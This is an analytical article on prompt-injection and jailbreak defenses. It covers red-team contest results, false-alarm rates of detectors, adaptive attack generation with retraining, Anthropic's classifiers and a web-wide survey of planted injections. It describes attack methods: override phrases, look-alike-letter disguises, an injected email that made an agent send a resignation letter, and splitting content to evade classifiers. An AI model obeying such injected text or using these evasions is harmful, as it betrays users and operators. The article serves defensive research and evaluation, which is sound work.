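The competition didn't include a filter, but the attacks give some indication of how well signatures might work. Dziemian and colleagues looked for families of attacks that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes of wording. They found five, and the most successful worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models. A similarity filter could probably block most of that family once someone had reported one example. But the five families made up only 117 of the 2,679 successful attacks the researchers examined, about 4 percent. Signatures might catch more than that, because other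 attacks may resemble each other within a single scenario.

Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model in the contest, with success rates of 44 to 81 percent, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. NIST also notes this pattern. A defender who collected signatures from attacks on weak models would therefore learn little about what threatens a strong one.

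### Low success rates and broken systems

In each contest, only a small share of attempts succeeded, yet players broke most or all of the systems.

| Contest | Attempts | Share that succeeded | What players broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML, 2024 | 137,063 | 4.0% | all 44 defenses |
| LLMail-Inject, first phase | 370,724 | under 1% | every detector |
| Gray Swan agents, spring 2025 | 1.8 million | 3.4% | all 22 models |
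| Indirect injection, late 2025 | 271,588 | 3.2% | all 13 models |

The two results are compatible because a system counts as broken after one success, however many attempts failed. Players made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.5 percent of them, or about 60, succeeded. In the SaTML contest, 4 percent of chats succeeded, but a team that attacked a given defense eventually broke it 51 percent of the time.

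Two models can also both count as "broken" when attackers succeeded far more often against one than the other. Players caused 13 of 37 harmful behaviors in Claude Opus 4.5 and all 37 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt against Claude had had the same 0.5 percent chance of success and players had spread their attempts evenly, they would have caused about 30 of the 37, according to the formula for repeated tries. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, and an operator would want to know which ones.

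A contest's success rate can depend on what counts as an attempt. In the indirect injection contest, 3.2 percent of all attempts succeeded, but 12.8 percent of the 67,634 attempts that players submitted for judging did. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gives an average success rate of 12.7 percent for Gray Swan's earlier contest, although 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4 percent. Those two figures may also differ because they count attempts differently.

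### How far contests resemble real attacks

Unlike a stranger with an email account, contest players know the target, get an answer to every try and risk nothing by failing. Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as a measure of how often attacks succeed in the real world.

Real attackers have advantages too. A thief may expect to gain far more than a share of the $40,000 in prizes offered to the 464 players in the indirect injection contest, and can spend months on one target. Many contest players are beginners. LLMail-Inject was held partly to educate people about indirect injection, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge* (2025). The average player's results are therefore a poor guide to what an expert could do. In the 464-player contest, four people wrote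 every attack in four of the five reusable families.

Contests compare defenses better than they predict losses, because the players have the same advantages against every defense. LLMail-Inject shows most clearly that a text classifier is easier to beat than a judge, and that a combination is harder to beat than either. Its targets were artificial, but the winning emails often resembled ordinary office mail, as did the one used against ChatGPT.

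Organizers are moving toward more realistic targets. Gray Swan's indirect injection contest has returned several times, most recently in August 2026, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports a new platform with $300,000 in prizes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week bug bounty, under way in November, in which players attack production agents and the software that connects those agents to their tools. This should better show how filters perform in real products, where an attacker has to get past both the filter and the model.

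## False alarms and how strict a filter can be

A filter that blocked every email would have stopped every attack in LLMail-Inject, but it would also have made the assistant unusable. An operator can make most filters stricter by adding rules or lowering the score at which they block a text. Either change makes the filter flag more text, which can mean more false alarms because nearly everything an agent reads is harmless.

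### 9,999 false alarms for 90 attacks

Suppose an agent reads 1,000,000 documents, 100 of which contain attacks, and its filter has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate. The filter catches 90 attacks but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless documents. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or 0.9 percent, are real.

Better recall hardly changes this. If the filter caught all 100 attacks, 1.0 percent of its alarms would be real. Lowering the false positive rate makes a large difference, as the table shows for a filter that still catches 90 of the 100 attacks.

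| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 90% |

If a share *b* of documents contain attacks, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then precision, the share of alarms that are real, is *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When attacks are rare, 1 − *b* is almost 1, so *f* must be about as small as *br* for half of the alarms to be real. Here *br* is 0.009 percent.

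The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare the condition is. Axelsson (2000) illustrated it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that logs 1,000,000 events a day, with two intrusions that leave ten entries each. Even if a monitor detected every intrusion, its false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for 66 percent of its alarms to be real. Lowering its detection rate to 70 percent would reduce that share only to 58 percent.

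Somebody has to answer these alarms. No one had studied how false alarms affect the operators of intrusion detection systems, but Axelsson took research in power stations and paper mills to suggest that most operators lose faith in a device whose alarms are wrong half the time. Intruders also benefit when people ignore a device, and Axelsson cites a 1948 source for the old advice to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

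Many prompt filters block text without human review, so their false alarms don't wear out an operator. Precision instead determines how many harmless documents the filter withholds for each attack it catches, which is 111 in the example. A company might accept that for an agent that can make payments, but probably not for one that summarizes the news.

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, applied the base-rate argument to prompt injection and compared detectors at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Their own detector caught 65.3 percent of attacks, and the best earlier one, Meta's PromptGuard, caught 9.4 percent. The comparison favors their detector because they trained it on another part of the same benchmark. In the million documents, it would still raise about 1,000 false alarms while catching 65 attacks. The ratio is worse for a company that filters all traffic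 to a popular chatbot, since users rarely have a reason to inject instructions into their own conversations.

### Four levels of paranoia

OWASP's Core Rule Set for web application firewalls lets users set this trade-off themselves. Each rule belongs to one of four "paranoia levels", and choosing a level also turns on the rules in all lower levels.

The CRS project's *Paranoia Levels* recommends level 1 for every website, because the rules at that level rarely cause false alarms. Level 2 suits a site that handles real user data, such as an online shop, and level 3 suits online banking. Level 4 is for an organization's most valuable systems. Its rules detect almost every attack but also flag a lot of legitimate traffic. Cloudflare offers the same four levels in its commercial firewall, with level 1 as the default.

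An operator who chooses a high level has to write exclusions, which turn off a rule for a particular page or form field. At level 4 this can take many weeks. Without exclusions, the firewall may block so many customers that the company switches off the whole rule set. The project therefore suggests running the stricter rules without blocking at first, so the operator can fix the false alarms before the rules start blocking.

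Prompt filters could use the same trial mode, but exclusions would work less well for them. A postcode field has one narrow purpose, whereas an email can contain anything. An exclusion for newsletters that quote attack phrases would also let through an attack written to look like a newsletter.

Firewalls have a second setting, the blocking threshold. Each matching rule adds 2 to 5 points to a request's score, and the firewall blocks the request if the total reaches the threshold, normally 5. In *ModSec-Learn*, Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024) tested the SQL injection rules on 5,000 attacks and 5,000 harmless queries. At each level they chose the threshold that gave a 1 percent false positive rate. Level 1, with 20 rules, caught 92.5 percent of the attacks. Level 2, with 51 rules, caught 75.5 percent, and levels 3 and 4 each caught 68.6 percent.

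At a fixed threshold, adding rules to a firewall cannot make it miss more attacks, because rules only add points to a query's score. But the extra rules also gave points to harmless queries, so holding false alarms at 1 percent required a higher threshold. That higher threshold let through attacks that matched only a few rules.

The extra rules still contained useful information. When a program learned from 40,000 examples how much weight to give each rule, detection at levels 2 to 4 rose to about 99 percent. The examples came from the same collection as the test, so this is little evidence of how well the filter would detect new attacks. But it suggests that people are bad at guessing how much weight a suspicious sign deserves, especially if they set the weights without looking at harmless traffic.

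The maintainers sometimes decide against a stricter rule. *False Negatives, False Positives* (Michela Toscano, 2025) describes a report that the firewall had let through thousands of requests with SQL commands in the header that identifies the visitor's browser. Extending four existing rules to that header raised detection to 82 percent at level 2 but caused false alarms. Although the project generally prefers false alarms to missed attacks, the team left the rules unchanged, partly because the commands looked like random garbage that would not have worked.

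### Harmless text with suspicious words

A filter's false positive rate depends on which harmless texts the tester chooses. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a deliberately difficult set called NotInject. They looked for words that are more common in attacks than in ordinary requests, and a language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant ones. The language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words. A leading detector flagged a question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning in one's code, just because it contained the word "ignore".

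The table shows how often several detectors flagged the NotInject sentences and how many attacks they caught in other test sets.

| Detector (2024) | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99% | 97% |
| Deepset | 95% | 92% |
| Protect AI v2 | 43% | 49% |
| Lakera Guard | 12% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | under 1% | 28% |
| InjecGuard | 13% | 77% |

PromptGuard caught nearly every attack but also flagged nearly every harmless sentence that contained a suspicious word. Llama Guard 3 flagged few of those harmless sentences but missed many attacks. InjecGuard, later called PIGuard, did best in the table on the two measures combined.

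Li and Liu achieved this by testing their detector on every word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single fragment cannot be an attack, so each one the detector flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences around those fragments and retrained the detector on them. The share of NotInject sentences it flagged fell from 36 to 13 percent, and its recall rose slightly. But the same language model had written the NotInject sentences in much the same way, so the test may overstate the improvement. The retrained detector also flagged 14 percent of ordinary harmless text, which is far too high a rate for the million documents.

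Newer models flag fewer of these sentences. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard flagged 3.5 percent of those with three suspicious words and WildGuard flagged 2.7 percent. Granite's rate rose from 1.8 percent with one such word to 10.6 percent with three. But these are general safety classifiers, and like Llama Guard 3 they may pass the sentences partly because they are not designed to detect injections.

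*PIDS-Bench*, published in September 2026, tested its own rule-based detector on 1,472 harmless texts about subjects such as security and the design of system prompts. Its makers wrote 600 of the texts and took the other 872 from public collections of requests and conversations. The detector flagged 337 of them, or 23 percent. On an ordinary test, it had raised no false alarms but caught only 3.5 percent of the attacks. These harmless texts were more than six times as likely to match the rules as the attacks in the ordinary test were. Hand-written patterns had very high precision in some earlier tests, but evidently not when the harmless text discusses attacks.

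The best of the benchmark's three learned detectors flagged 1.2 percent of ordinary harmless text, 31 percent of the 872 public texts and 48 percent of the 600 written ones. Adding 419 harmless examples similar to the written texts to its training data cut the rate on the written texts to 0.1 percent but left the rate on the public texts at 31 percent. This strengthens the doubt about InjecGuard's result, since a detector can learn to pass one kind of artificial sentence without learning to pass what people actually write.

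A different threshold would not have solved the problem, because the detector gave about a third of the 1,472 texts a score above 0.9 out of 1. A simpler detector gave 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking, so a filter like this could block people who are trying to prevent prompt injection.

The benchmark also tested attacks that disguise suspicious words with digits, look-alike letters or invisible characters. The best detector caught 99 percent of 405 such attacks, but its training had included all three kinds of disguise. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which had no training on this benchmark, caught 32 percent, slightly below its 37 percent on the ordinary test.

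Unfamiliar subjects caused detectors to miss attacks and to flag harmless text. One detector caught at least 99 percent of attacks in medical, legal and financial text but only 44 percent of those in computer code. Another flagged 25 percent of harmless legal text.

Unfamiliar formats caused more false alarms. When the researchers put harmless texts from the difficult set inside JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, the best detector flagged 72 percent of them. When the texts began with an official-looking instruction instead, it flagged 92 percent. These texts were already hard to classify, so the rates do not predict how often a company's filter would raise false alarms. But agents often receive JSON from their tools, so a detector this sensitive to format may flag harmless tool output.

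Some jailbreak detectors have a similar weakness. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) tested seven detectors, each set to flag about 5 percent of ordinary requests. On harmless requests that look malicious, such as a shopkeeper's question about common methods of shoplifting, one detector's false positive rate rose from 4 to 55 percent and another's from 5 to 32 percent. The rate more than doubled for two others and barely changed or fell for the remaining three.

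Adding such requests to the detectors' training usually reduced false alarms, but often lowered recall too. One detector's recall fell from 73 to 41 percent. The detector with the 55 percent false alarm rate cut it to 26 percent while still catching 99 percent of attacks. Zhang and colleagues' own detector flagged only 2 percent of these requests, helped by similar examples in its reference data.

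### When a false alarm stops the task

Agents read a lot of harmless text that resembles an attack. Security reports quote injections, company policies are mostly instructions, and colleagues email each other requests. If an agent needs to read 50 harmless documents for a task and its filter has a 1 percent false positive rate, the chance that the filter blocks at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39 percent. That chance grows with the number of documents, just as a persistent attacker's chance of getting past the filter grows with the number of attempts.

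Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured this in AgentDojo, a simulated office. Liu replayed the tool calls needed for 97 tasks, with no attacks present, and ran fifteen detectors on the 339 results. The table shows five of the detectors. A task counts as stopped if the detector flagged anything the agent had to read. The last column gives recall on a separate set with attacks, with the threshold set to flag 1 percent of that set's harmless outputs.

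| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks stopped | Attacks caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% |

In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password and pay a bill. PIGuard gave the highest possible attack score to the tool's short reply that the password had been updated. PIGuard also reduced the share of tasks an agent completed in Nasr and colleagues' tests of adaptive attacks. Protect AI v2 flagged only 1.2 percent of business emails and 0.5 percent of web pages, so a buyer who tested it only on those would not have foreseen its problems with tool outputs.

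The three newer detectors avoid most of these false alarms and still catch many attacks, at least when the attacks don't adapt. But AgentDojo's outputs are mostly records, lists and confirmations, so a detector that lets them all through could still wrongly flag a security report.

Filtering is harder when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. *PISanitizer* (2025) tested a defense that removes instructions from whatever the agent reads. With no attacks, the defense reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks the agent completed from 82 percent to 71 percent. In 11 of the 13 cases where the defense interfered, it had deleted harmless instructions that the task required. *PIShield* (2025), which describes a detector for instructions in untrusted data, acknowledges that the line between harmless and malicious instructions is often ambiguous.

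Under attack, the same defense increased completed tasks from 40 to 67 percent and reduced the attack success rate from 48 to 3 percent. By these figures, it would increase the total number of completed tasks only if attackers targeted more than about 29 percent of tasks. At one attack in 10,000 documents, they would target far fewer. Whether the defense is worth using therefore depends on how much damage a successful attack can do, which varies greatly from one agent to another.

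Operators can ease the trade-off by sending flagged text to a second, slower check instead of blocking it. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) estimates that a check by a language model takes about a second. At that rate, checking the 10,089 alarms in the first example would take less than three hours, compared with more than eleven days for all million documents. If the second check also had 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate, and its errors were independent of the first filter's, about 81 attacks and 100 harmless documents would remain flagged, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real.

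Assuming that the two checks make errors independently is optimistic, because a report that quotes an attack may mislead both. Liu found that two small language models given the user's request, which should help a second check, caught only 54 to 78 percent of attacks on agents at a 1 percent false positive rate. The best dedicated detector caught more without receiving the request.

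## Learned detectors and retraining on new attacks

A learned detector can catch attacks that nobody has written a signature for. Corll's detector caught 96 percent of the attacks in a test where 75 handwritten patterns caught 14 percent. But a detector learns from examples, and an attacker can look for text that differs from them.

### What a detector learns from its examples

To train a detector, a developer collects texts and labels each one as an attack or harmless. Most developers start from a language model already trained on ordinary English. The model computes the probability *p* that each text is an attack. The penalty is −ln *p* if the text is an attack and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is harmless. An attack scored 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total penalty, and one scored 0.1 adds 2.30. The training program repeatedly makes small changes to the model's parameters to lower the total. The developer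 then uses a separate set of texts to choose the score above which the detector blocks a text.

The penalty depends only on the score, so training doesn't distinguish good reasons for a score from bad ones. If most of the attacks contain "ignore" and few of the harmless texts do, a detector can get a low penalty by relying on that word. It then works like a looser signature list, which may also recognize "disregard" and "forget" but misses attacks without such wording and flags harmless sentences that contain the trigger words. Meta's first PromptGuard flagged 99 percent of the NotInject sentences, which are harmless but contain such words.

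*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* shows the effect of one such phrase. It reports tests of the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, Meta's newer detector, on about 1,000 cases in which a tool's output contained a planted instruction. With GPT-4o as the agent, 34.4 percent of the plain instructions succeeded without the detector and 33.8 percent with it. When the same instructions came with a command to ignore everything earlier, 38.6 percent succeeded without the detector and 0.1 percent with it.

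*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a much smaller agent. Meta's detector cut the success rate of explicit override attacks from 25 percent of tasks to zero. Against attacks that mention details such as the user's name to seem legitimate, it cut the rate only from 42 to 31 percent. Two teams outside Meta have now found this weakness.

### A ranking that changes with the test

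*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, May 2026) compared detectors trained on the same 694 prompts, 504 of which were attacks. One detector only counted words and word pairs. Two others, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, were small language models that took context into account. The paper also tested a ready-made detector from Protect AI without retraining it.

The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught at a 5 percent false positive rate. The first column covers new prompts from the same sources as the training data. The second covers a mix of harmful and ordinary requests, the third covers a mix of injections and the NotInject sentences, and the fourth covers a larger public collection of injections and harmless prompts.

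| Detector | Familiar sources | Harmful requests | Injections and NotInject | Public injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 62% | 28% | 54% | 15% |
| RoBERTa | 96% | 58% | 35% | 31% |
| DeBERTa | 94% | 52% | 60% | 29% |
| Protect AI | 27% | 21% | 0.3% | 33% |

RoBERTa is best in the first two columns, DeBERTa in the third and Protect AI's detector in the fourth. A buyer who saw only the fourth column might choose Protect AI's detector, which caught almost nothing in the third. RoBERTa and DeBERTa both had about two thirds lower recall on the public injections than on the familiar prompts.

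These figures are also somewhat generous, because Akinrele and Gowda calculated the 5 percent threshold separately for each collection, while an operator has to choose a single threshold before seeing the traffic. With thresholds chosen in advance and a score that weighs both kinds of error, the word counter did best in the third column.

The choice of training examples also mattered a great deal. The results for the three trained detectors are averages over three runs, each trained on a different sample from the same pool of prompts. DeBERTa's 60 percent in the third column has a standard deviation of 37 percentage points, so retraining on a similar set could produce a far better or far worse detector. The training set had only 694 prompts, and a larger one would probably make the results steadier. But Protect AI's detector didn't use this training set, and its results varied just as widely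 between collections.

Akinrele and Gowda also added signals to the word counter for typical attack language, such as an order to disregard rules. On familiar sources, recall at a 5 percent false positive rate rose from 62 to 64 percent. On the collection with the NotInject sentences, it fell from 54 to 5 percent. The detector had probably learned to rely on the signals because they predicted attacks well in training, but the NotInject sentences trigger them without being attacks.

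### Finding the attacks first

When a detector misses an attack, its maker can retrain it on that attack, release the new version and look for more attacks that work. Antivirus companies updated their signatures in much the same way, and new malware often spread for days or weeks before they had a signature for it. A company that generates its own attacks can avoid that delay because it doesn't have to wait for a victim.

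OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a cycle for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent, rewarding it for successful injections. The attacking model can test a text in a simulator, which returns the agent's full simulated reasoning and actions, then revise the text and try again.

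In one case, the attacking model wrote an email that the agent found while drafting an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI says that some attacks took the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and that some used strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. It retrained the agent on attacks like these and released the new version to all Atlas users in December 2025.

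This retraining changes the agent itself, and OpenAI also uses the attacks to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around it. The company hopes to stay ahead of attackers because it has more computing power than most of them and can read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot. It describes how the cycle works but publishes no success rates from before or after the update, so readers cannot judge how well it works. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online fraud, will probably never be completely solved.

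Finding attacks first protects users only if the company's attacker finds the kinds of attack that criminals will use. A large number of attacks doesn't guarantee this. The 7,680 ways to ask for the minutes of a meeting would make a large training set, but a model trained on them would learn to recognize only one request.

### 7,132 attacks and a weaker defense

In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether finding more attacks leads to a better defense. They ran two existing attack-finding programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against agents built on two small open models. Against Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer found 4,282 working attacks and PISmith found 7,132. The researchers then retrained a copy of the agent on each set of attacks and tested both copies against three attack methods not used in the training.

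The researchers retrained the agent in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the agent is rewarded for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. In imitation, it learns to copy the actions it took when there was no attack. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks were hijacked by the most successful of the three attack methods. The last column is for attacks found by PIPETTE, the researchers' own method.

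| Agent and retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) | 8 (20.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) | 1 (2.5%) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement | 10 (25.0%) | 11 (27.5%) | 4 (10.0%) |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 (15.0%) | 8 (20.0%) | 2 (5.0%) |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defense in three of the four rows, but the gap is large only in the first. The other rows differ by one or two tasks. The results are good evidence that more attacks don't reliably produce a better defense, but much weaker evidence that they produce a worse one.

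He and colleagues suspected that many of the attacks were rewordings of a few strategies. They had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a short list of strategies. Another model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well that list explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.2. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the first two rounds, even though its collection kept growing.

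PIPETTE gives its attack finder a bonus for each success that the strategies already on the list don't explain, so a reworded old attack gets almost no bonus. Its score reached about 0.6, and it found the most attacks, 8,299. Variety is therefore a plausible reason for the better defense, but the larger number of attacks may also have helped. Nobody has checked the judging model against human judgments, and the researchers don't claim that repeated strategies are the only cause.

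Retraining can also make an agent less useful. Llama-8B completed 40 percent of ordinary tasks before retraining and 15 percent after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks. PIPETTE's full method adds a reward for individual words, based on whether the agent would be more likely to write them if told to ignore the injection. After this training, the agent completed 41 percent of ordinary tasks.

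He and colleagues tested the full method on three agents against two programs that revise their attacks about 250 times per task. The stronger program hijacked an undefended agent built on GPT-OSS-20B in 37 of 40 tasks, and the retrained version of that agent in 4. With Qwen3.6-27B, the number of hijacked tasks fell from 28 to 2. These are large improvements, although 40 tasks is a small sample.

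He and colleagues chose tasks in which simple attacks had already succeeded against an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't estimate how often attacks would succeed in general. The programs that revised the attacks used a small model (4 billion parameters), and a stronger attacker might do better. The researchers were testing their own method, and they plan to release the code on publication. They ran the cycle only once. Another round would require finding new attacks against the retrained agent, and they point out that a single round cannot reveal weaknesses that retraining introduces.

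### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

Learned filters have their best record against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called a constitution. A language model writes harmless and harmful conversations for each subject, and Anthropic expands these by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the list and generate new examples. One classifier checks the user's message, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

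Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions in a field. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some got harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

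The prototype also refused too many harmless requests. A later, cheaper version raised refusals in real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent. In an automated test, it refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model without classifiers. The 4,720 hours are evidence only about the strict prototype.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people try to break several later designs. The older design has one classifier for messages and another for answers, and attackers found ways to hide harmful content from classifiers that saw only one or the other. The newer designs therefore judge each answer together with the message that prompted it. The table counts serious breaks, in which a single attack method drew answers with at least half the usual detail to more than five of eight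 questions.

| Design | Attackers' queries | Serious breaks | Breaks per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for doubtful cases | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four breaks, so the two observed are only weak evidence of an improvement. The two newer designs together had 7 breaks, compared with about 15 expected at the older rate, which is harder to attribute to chance. The comparison is still rough because Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards before testing the third design.

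The final system uses a probe as its first stage. It takes less than a fortieth as much compute to run as the single classifier in the second row, and flags 0.05 percent of conversations in real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got the system to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. Expert attackers outside the reward program did break one of the earlier designs, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

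Anthropic designed and reported all of these tests, although the attackers in the 2025 test included many outsiders. The tests show that a learned filter can withstand attackers who adapt, with tolerable drawbacks.

An email assistant's filter has a harder job because the request it must catch may look legitimate. The people attacking Anthropic's prototype also needed one method that worked on most of the questions, whereas someone attacking an email assistant may need to succeed only once. The prototype's classifiers were also far more capable than most input filters, because they were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time.

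### DataFilter and PIShield

DataFilter, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Saudi research institute KACST, is a learned filter for prompt injection. It takes the user's request and the outside text, and returns the text with any injected instructions removed. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 19,000 ordinary examples, planting instructions from one example in the data of another. An early version that didn't receive the user's request stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but only by deleting every instruction, including harmless ones.

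The finished version of DataFilter reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from as much as 42.5 percent without a defense to at most 1.2 percent. The agent completed 79.4 percent of ordinary tasks with the filter and 81.4 percent without it. The researchers then wrote attacks aimed at DataFilter, and at most 1 percent succeeded.

An automated search did far better, hijacking the agent 83 percent of the time against DataFilter, compared with 94 percent against Prompt Guard 2 and 100 percent without a defense. Chawin Sitawarin, a researcher behind *The Attacker Moves Second* who is not one of DataFilter's developers, supplied these results. The search assumed that the attacker knew how the defense worked, which *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* calls an unrealistic but useful worst case. DataFilter was still the best of the five defenses in that test, and it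 added less than a twentieth of a cent to the cost of a task.

PIShield is a probe that looks for signs of an instruction in a text. Its developers, at Pennsylvania State University and Duke University, ran 20,000 texts, half of them with planted instructions, through an open model and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. According to the *PIShield* paper, the probe on average missed 1.4 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of harmless texts, and it took about 0.03 seconds per text. The harmless texts came from collections of questions and reading passages, so the false alarm rate could be much higher for office email, which is full of instructions.

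The developers also attacked PIShield with full access to its classifier and the model behind it. They optimized 100 texts from each of four collections, and the detector missed 2 percent from one collection and none from the others. They suggest that any text strong enough to control the agent also becomes easier to detect. In LLMail-Inject, emails that avoided the detectors were less likely to control the assistant, which gives this idea some support.

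But the developers used only a gradient method, which Nasr and colleagues consider unreliable against language models, and stopped after 100 rounds. They didn't try a search like the one that defeated DataFilter, or ask people to attack it. In LLMail-Inject, 44 percent of teams beat TaskTracker, another probe. PIShield's result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the detector would still work against a determined attacker.

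### Higher costs and closed holes

Retraining has so far only made successful attacks harder to find, whereas parameterized queries closed the hole behind SQL injection. The added difficulty can still be very useful. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers found four methods that got all eight questions answered despite the older classifiers, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one such method against the single classifier that replaced the older ones, and it took 100 hours.

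If an attacker's time is worth $100 an hour, the cost of a break rises from $2,700 to $10,000. That would deter someone who expects to gain $5,000 but make little difference to someone who expects $500,000. One break is too few for a good estimate, but any defense that only raises costs will fail to deter an attacker who expects to gain enough. Disguising an attack can also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Two disguises that worked on the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74 percent to 32 percent with one and 49 percent with the other.

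Regular retraining can force an attacker to find a new attack for each version of the detector. For this to work, the defender has to learn about the old attack, which the victim may never notice, and the new version has to block more than rewordings of it. If the detector is free to download, as Prompt Guard 2 is, the attacker can start searching for a way past each new version on the day it comes out.

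## Attacks on deployed agents and limits on what an agent may do

Almost every attacker described so far was a researcher, a contest player or a program written by one. There is less evidence about real attackers. The largest search for their injections, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (April 2026), checked 1.2 billion web pages for 3,963 known phrases.

### Eight pages in a million

The pages came from 24.8 million hosts, or named sites, and made up about half of one month's snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The phrases matched 27,860 times. After checking the matches, partly by hand, the researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages (about 8 in a million) at 285 sites.

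The phrase list would have flagged 20,350 pages if used as a filter, 10,674 of them wrongly. Many of the wrongly flagged pages were tutorials, documentation or news articles about prompt injection. The false positive rate would have been about 0.0009 percent, but more than half of the flagged pages would have been false alarms because real injections are rare.

The sites' own operators, rather than criminals, had placed 81 percent of the confirmed injections, often to annoy or turn away the programs that collect text for AI companies. The table shows the apparent aims of a larger set of 15,387 injections, which includes some from two search engines for internet-connected computers. An injection can have more than one aim.

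| Apparent aim | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Prevent reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The people who wrote these injections also showed little sign of adapting. 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the injections, so a short list of signatures would match nearly all of them. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had copied a year earlier, 66 percent already contained an injection at that time.

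The researchers tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in only 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6 percent). Small models did so most often, in 8 percent of trials when they received the page as plain text. The commercial models did so in 5 of 800 trials. However, an attacker gains little from manipulating a summary, and the test did not include agents with tools.

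### What a keyword search misses

A keyword search finds only injections that contain the keywords. The study reports that 99 percent of the injections tried to replace the model's task outright, and recommends that defenders look for such overrides first. But the search phrases were mostly built from known patterns such as overrides and changes of role, so the 99 percent figure partly reflects the choice of phrases. Similarly, the 54 templates cover 95 percent of the injections the phrases could find, but the share of all injections they cover is unknown.

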